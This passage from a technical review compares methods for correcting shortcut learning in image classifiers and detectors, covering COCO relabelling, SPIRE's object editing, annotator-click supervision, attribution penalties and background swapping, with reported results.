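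The theory predicts an advantage for matching labels when the old labels have systematic gaps. But the annotators also changed the definitions, and their guidelines for COCO exclude stools, wheelchairs and auditorium seats from "chair". Training on the new labels lowered Faster R-CNN's chair score on the old test from 21.6 to 18.0. For "person", it raised the score on the new test from 37.6 to 42.4 and lowered the score on the old one by only 0.1 points, which looks more like the effect of filling gaps. Ma and colleagues also dropped images in which no object met the new guidelines, so the images differ slightly too. They measured only detection accuracy.

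The COCO work took 135 annotators and 7 inspectors 19 days, and the Open Images work took 35 annotators and 5 inspectors 9 days.

Later projects have also relabelled COCO and retrained detectors. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports that models trained on its corrected outlines learned faster and outscored larger models trained on the old ones. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) has a better test because its test labels come from Sama-COCO, a separate re-annotation. Faster R-CNN's average precision on those labels rose from 34.3 to 35.4 overall and from 19.6 to 21.2 on small objects. However, *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) found that training on Sama-COCO itself gave about the same scores as training on the original COCO labels. All these comparisons measure accuracy, so they show that better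 labels sometimes help a detector a little, but not whether it relies less on context.

### Corrected answers for vision-language models

Newer projects correct the training data of models that answer questions about pictures. For *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) collected questions on which such a model had been marked wrong, many of them generated from COCO's labels. People checked a sample of 100 of these failures and found that the stored answer was wrong in 37, so the model may well have been right in those cases. Qi and Wang therefore had three language models check the answers before using them for training.

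The retrained model answered 82.8% of similar held-out failures correctly, up from 10.0%. Its accuracy on a separate, independently labelled set rose from 87.4% to 92.4%. But on the questions in that set that contained a negation, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.7%, even though the model now answered 88.9% of its held-out negation failures correctly. It had started to make mistakes about absent objects, which were rare in the new training data, and a test on the held-out failures alone would have missed these mistakes.

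*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) describes training labels that leave no unknowns, because a language model marks every category on a fixed list as present or absent in each image. A program then uses these labels to reward accurate descriptions. The labellers refined their instructions until a fresh random sample of 30 labels contained no errors. This is a weak check, because even if one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time.

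### Adding and removing objects

Some repairs edit the pictures instead of the labels. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents one such method, SPIRE. Its main example is a COCO classifier that recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without people.

That difference alone doesn't prove a shortcut, since a racket without a player may be smaller or partly hidden. SPIRE therefore covers the people in pictures that show both a person and a racket, then runs the classifier again. The classifier's answer for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time, although the racket was still there. For one of these pictures, an attribution map suggested that the person didn't matter.

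SPIRE breaks the dependence between rackets and people by adding edited copies of the training pictures. In a set of 200 pictures, for example, 90 might show a racket and a person, 90 neither, 10 only a racket and 10 only a person. From the pictures with both, SPIRE makes 40 copies without the person and 40 without the racket. From the pictures with neither, it makes 40 copies with an added racket and 40 with an added person. Each of the four groups then has 90 pictures, so the presence of a person no longer helps predict whether there is a racket.

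Choosing these numbers also keeps the edits from becoming a new shortcut. If the program only covered people in racket pictures, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the classifier could learn to use grey boxes to predict rackets. Instead, a racket appears in half of the pictures with something erased and half of those with something added.

Plumb and colleagues applied the first step to about 2,700 pairs of COCO categories and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the classifier's answer for the other at least 40% of the time. They then retrained the affected parts of the classifier's final layer. On test pictures weighted so that the companion object gives no help, average precision over these pairs rose from 46.2 to 47.3. The gap in recognition between pictures with and without the companion shrank by 14%, and the gap in false alarms by 28%, so most of the dependence remained.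 Ordinary mAP fell from 64.1 to 63.7, but mAP on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual situations, rose from 38.9 to 41.3.

The repair worked much better on a simpler task, telling runways from streets. Removing the aeroplanes from runway pictures changed the classifier's answer 50.7% of the time. After the repair, average precision on the reweighted test rose from 48.9 to 83.2. The labels for this task came from the words "runway" and "street" in captions, and the experiment excluded pictures whose captions had neither word. If people mention a runway mainly when an aeroplane is on it, empty runways drop out of the dataset, and the result can't be distinguished from a skewed choice of images.

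Uneven omission could have produced one of the 29 patterns, in which the presence of a cat lowered the score for "tie". According to the labels, cats appear in 1% of the pictures with ties and 4% of all pictures. Either cats and ties rarely appear together in COCO, or annotators who had found the cat overlooked the tie. SPIRE can't distinguish between these explanations, but searching the cat pictures for unlabelled ties could.

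### Clicks as clues to an object's location

SPIRE needs outlines of both objects, which are expensive. Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, tried something that annotation software could record for nothing, the place where an annotator clicks. They repeated the labelling of the ImageNet and COCO training images with one annotator per image and saved the mouse movements and clicks, as ImageNet-AB and COCO-AB. About 83% of the ImageNet clicks fell inside the object's box, and 92% of the COCO icons landed on the right object. (The single COCO annotator found only 61.9% of the categories recorded in each image, which shows why COCO's makers used eight.)

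During training, the network had to predict the click position as well as the category. Han and colleagues trained other networks to predict random points, to check whether any benefit came from the click locations or just from having an extra task. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Random points | Real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
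| Accuracy on misleading backgrounds | 26.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Accuracy with objects moved to new positions and backgrounds | 31.9 | 31.5 | 33.5 |
| COCO mAP | 73.0 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Dependence on other objects, COCO (lower is better) | 25.0 | 24.9 | 24.5 |

Han and colleagues conclude that clicks reduce spurious correlations. Their tests with moved objects support this, but their tests with misleading backgrounds don't, because random points worked just as well as clicks there. Clicks did reduce the network's dependence on other COCO objects, but only very slightly. A click shows the network where an object is but doesn't stop it from using the rest of the image.

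Repeating the annotation cost $24,000 for ImageNet and $10,000 for COCO. Using ten annotators per image would have cost ten times as much. A team already labelling a new dataset would only have to record the annotators' clicks.

### Penalising evidence outside the object

A more forceful approach is to penalise a network for using the wrong pixels. For each training image, someone supplies a mask $m$ that is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss in the original method, "right for the right reasons", is

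$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how much the output would change with each pixel, and multiplying it by $m$ keeps only its values at the irrelevant pixels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This has a loophole. A network's output can be flat at the exact training picture and still change steeply if the background differs slightly. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient that small changes $\xi$ to the irrelevant pixels can produce:

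$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\rVert$$

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they tried random sampling, a search that follows the gradient, and a calculated upper bound. The table shows results for the gradient search. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst, typically those where the shortcut misleads it. Core sensitivity compares how strongly the output reacts to changes in the object versus the rest of the image.

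| Training | Skin lesions, worst group | Plants, worst group | Salient ImageNet, core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7% | 52.5% | 48.5 |
| Original penalty | 63.0% | 64.8% | 51.6 |
| Penalty with gradient search | 66.7% | 79.2% | 68.5 |

All three measures concern the network's behaviour rather than the appearance of its maps, so the results are good evidence that a penalty can reduce reliance on irrelevant pixels. On Salient ImageNet, the stronger penalty reduced this reliance without lowering average accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues also found that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough, which saves work because people have to draw them.

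### Better maps without better behaviour

A network can satisfy a penalty on its maps without changing much else. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They put pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and tied each kind of clothing to a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then compared several ways of using the outlines of the clothes in training.

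One method adds copies of the pictures that show only the object. Another penalises values in the attribution map that fall outside the object, and a third matches the map to the object's outline. Dembinsky and colleagues tested all of them on pictures in which the cue no longer went with the category. They also showed each network the object alone and the cue alone to see which it could use.

Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and made the networks depend more on the object. The two map-based methods raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of the map's importance that fell on the object by up to 14 points. So the methods that most improved the explanations did little to improve the networks' behaviour. The accuracy gains are somewhat overstated for every method, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's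 strength by its score on the test without the shortcut.

In one case, a combination of methods made a network more accurate and less dependent on the patch. Its explanation maps also looked better, but they became worse at predicting which pixels affected its output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps' focus towards the object more than it had shifted the network's reliance.

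The results don't contradict those of Ghitu and colleagues, because Dembinsky and colleagues used ordinary gradients and did not test the stronger penalty. The type of shortcut also matters. Showing only the object removes a patch or a background, but a tint covers the object too, and the gains with tints were small and unreliable.

*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes segmentation models that outline an object correctly but label it based on a correlated cue, so the label can be wrong. An auditor who checked only the outline would miss the shortcut.

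### Replacing or hiding parts of the picture

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use a second network to cut objects out of their backgrounds, fill the holes and recombine the pieces. Their classifiers relied less on the background even when the training set contained no picture that broke the correlation. If every mouse in a dataset lies on a desk, for example, the method can produce a picture of a mouse on a sofa, which relabelling can't do. But it can do harm when labels are incomplete. If the desk has an unlabelled keyboard on it, the method may paste a dog into that scene and give the classifier another picture in which a visible keyboard is treated as absent.

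Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently*, hide the regions that most influence a classifier and train it to give the same answer from the rest. For one version of CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet's categories. Neither result measures reliance on a particular shortcut. In a picture labeled "hummingbird", hiding the bird feeder makes the classifier use the bird, but hiding the bird strengthens the shortcut from feeder to label. Chen and colleagues filter out masks that destroy the picture's meaning, so the outcome depends on how well that filter works.

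### Which repair fits which cause

| Repair | Missing labels | Companion objects without a category | Skewed image collection | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the labels | Yes | No | No | Annotators, or a strong classifier |
| Adding and removing objects | Partly | Yes, once someone locates the companion | Yes | Outlines of both objects |
| Swapping backgrounds or showing only the object | Ranking errors only | Yes, if the companion can be cut away | Yes | Outlines, or a network that finds them |
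| Penalising evidence outside the object | Ranking errors only | Partly | Partly | Masks for some images |

Completing the labels is the only repair here whose success would identify missing labels as the cause. Hiding the context can help whatever the cause. Take equal numbers of street and kitchen pictures with the earlier labelling propensities of 0.9 and 0.3. A classifier that can't see the setting learns the average score, which is 0.54 for a clear bicycle and 0.24 for a doubtful one. The order is right again, although every score is still too low and nobody has added a label. (Propensity weighting and some losses for missing labels can raise such scores.)

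SPIRE would remove only part of the problem, because it balances the recorded labels and not the objects actually in the pictures. Suppose 1,000 pictures have a laptop and 1,000 don't, and 200 in each group show a cup. Annotators labelled 60 of the cups beside laptops and 180 of the others. SPIRE would paste laptops into about 188 pictures with a labelled cup and 188 without one, until the label "cup" was equally common with and without a laptop. But the 140 unlabelled cups beside laptops would still count as absent. The labelling propensity for cups beside laptops would rise from 0.3 to about 0.63, still below the 0.9 for cups without a laptop.

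The main difficulty with companion objects that have no category is finding them. COCO has no outlines for stickers on skin, and ImageNet has none for bird feeders. Plumb and colleagues used a simple program to locate the stickers roughly, and average precision on the reweighted test rose from 71.0 to 76.4. SpuFix needs no outlines because it subtracts a known cue's contribution from the score, but someone still has to recognise the cue.

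All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also require a label on each image for whether the spurious cue is present. Those labels can be incomplete too. If the cue is a watermark and annotators miss it in some images, the correction treats those images as unmarked, and some supposed counterexamples still contain the shortcut.
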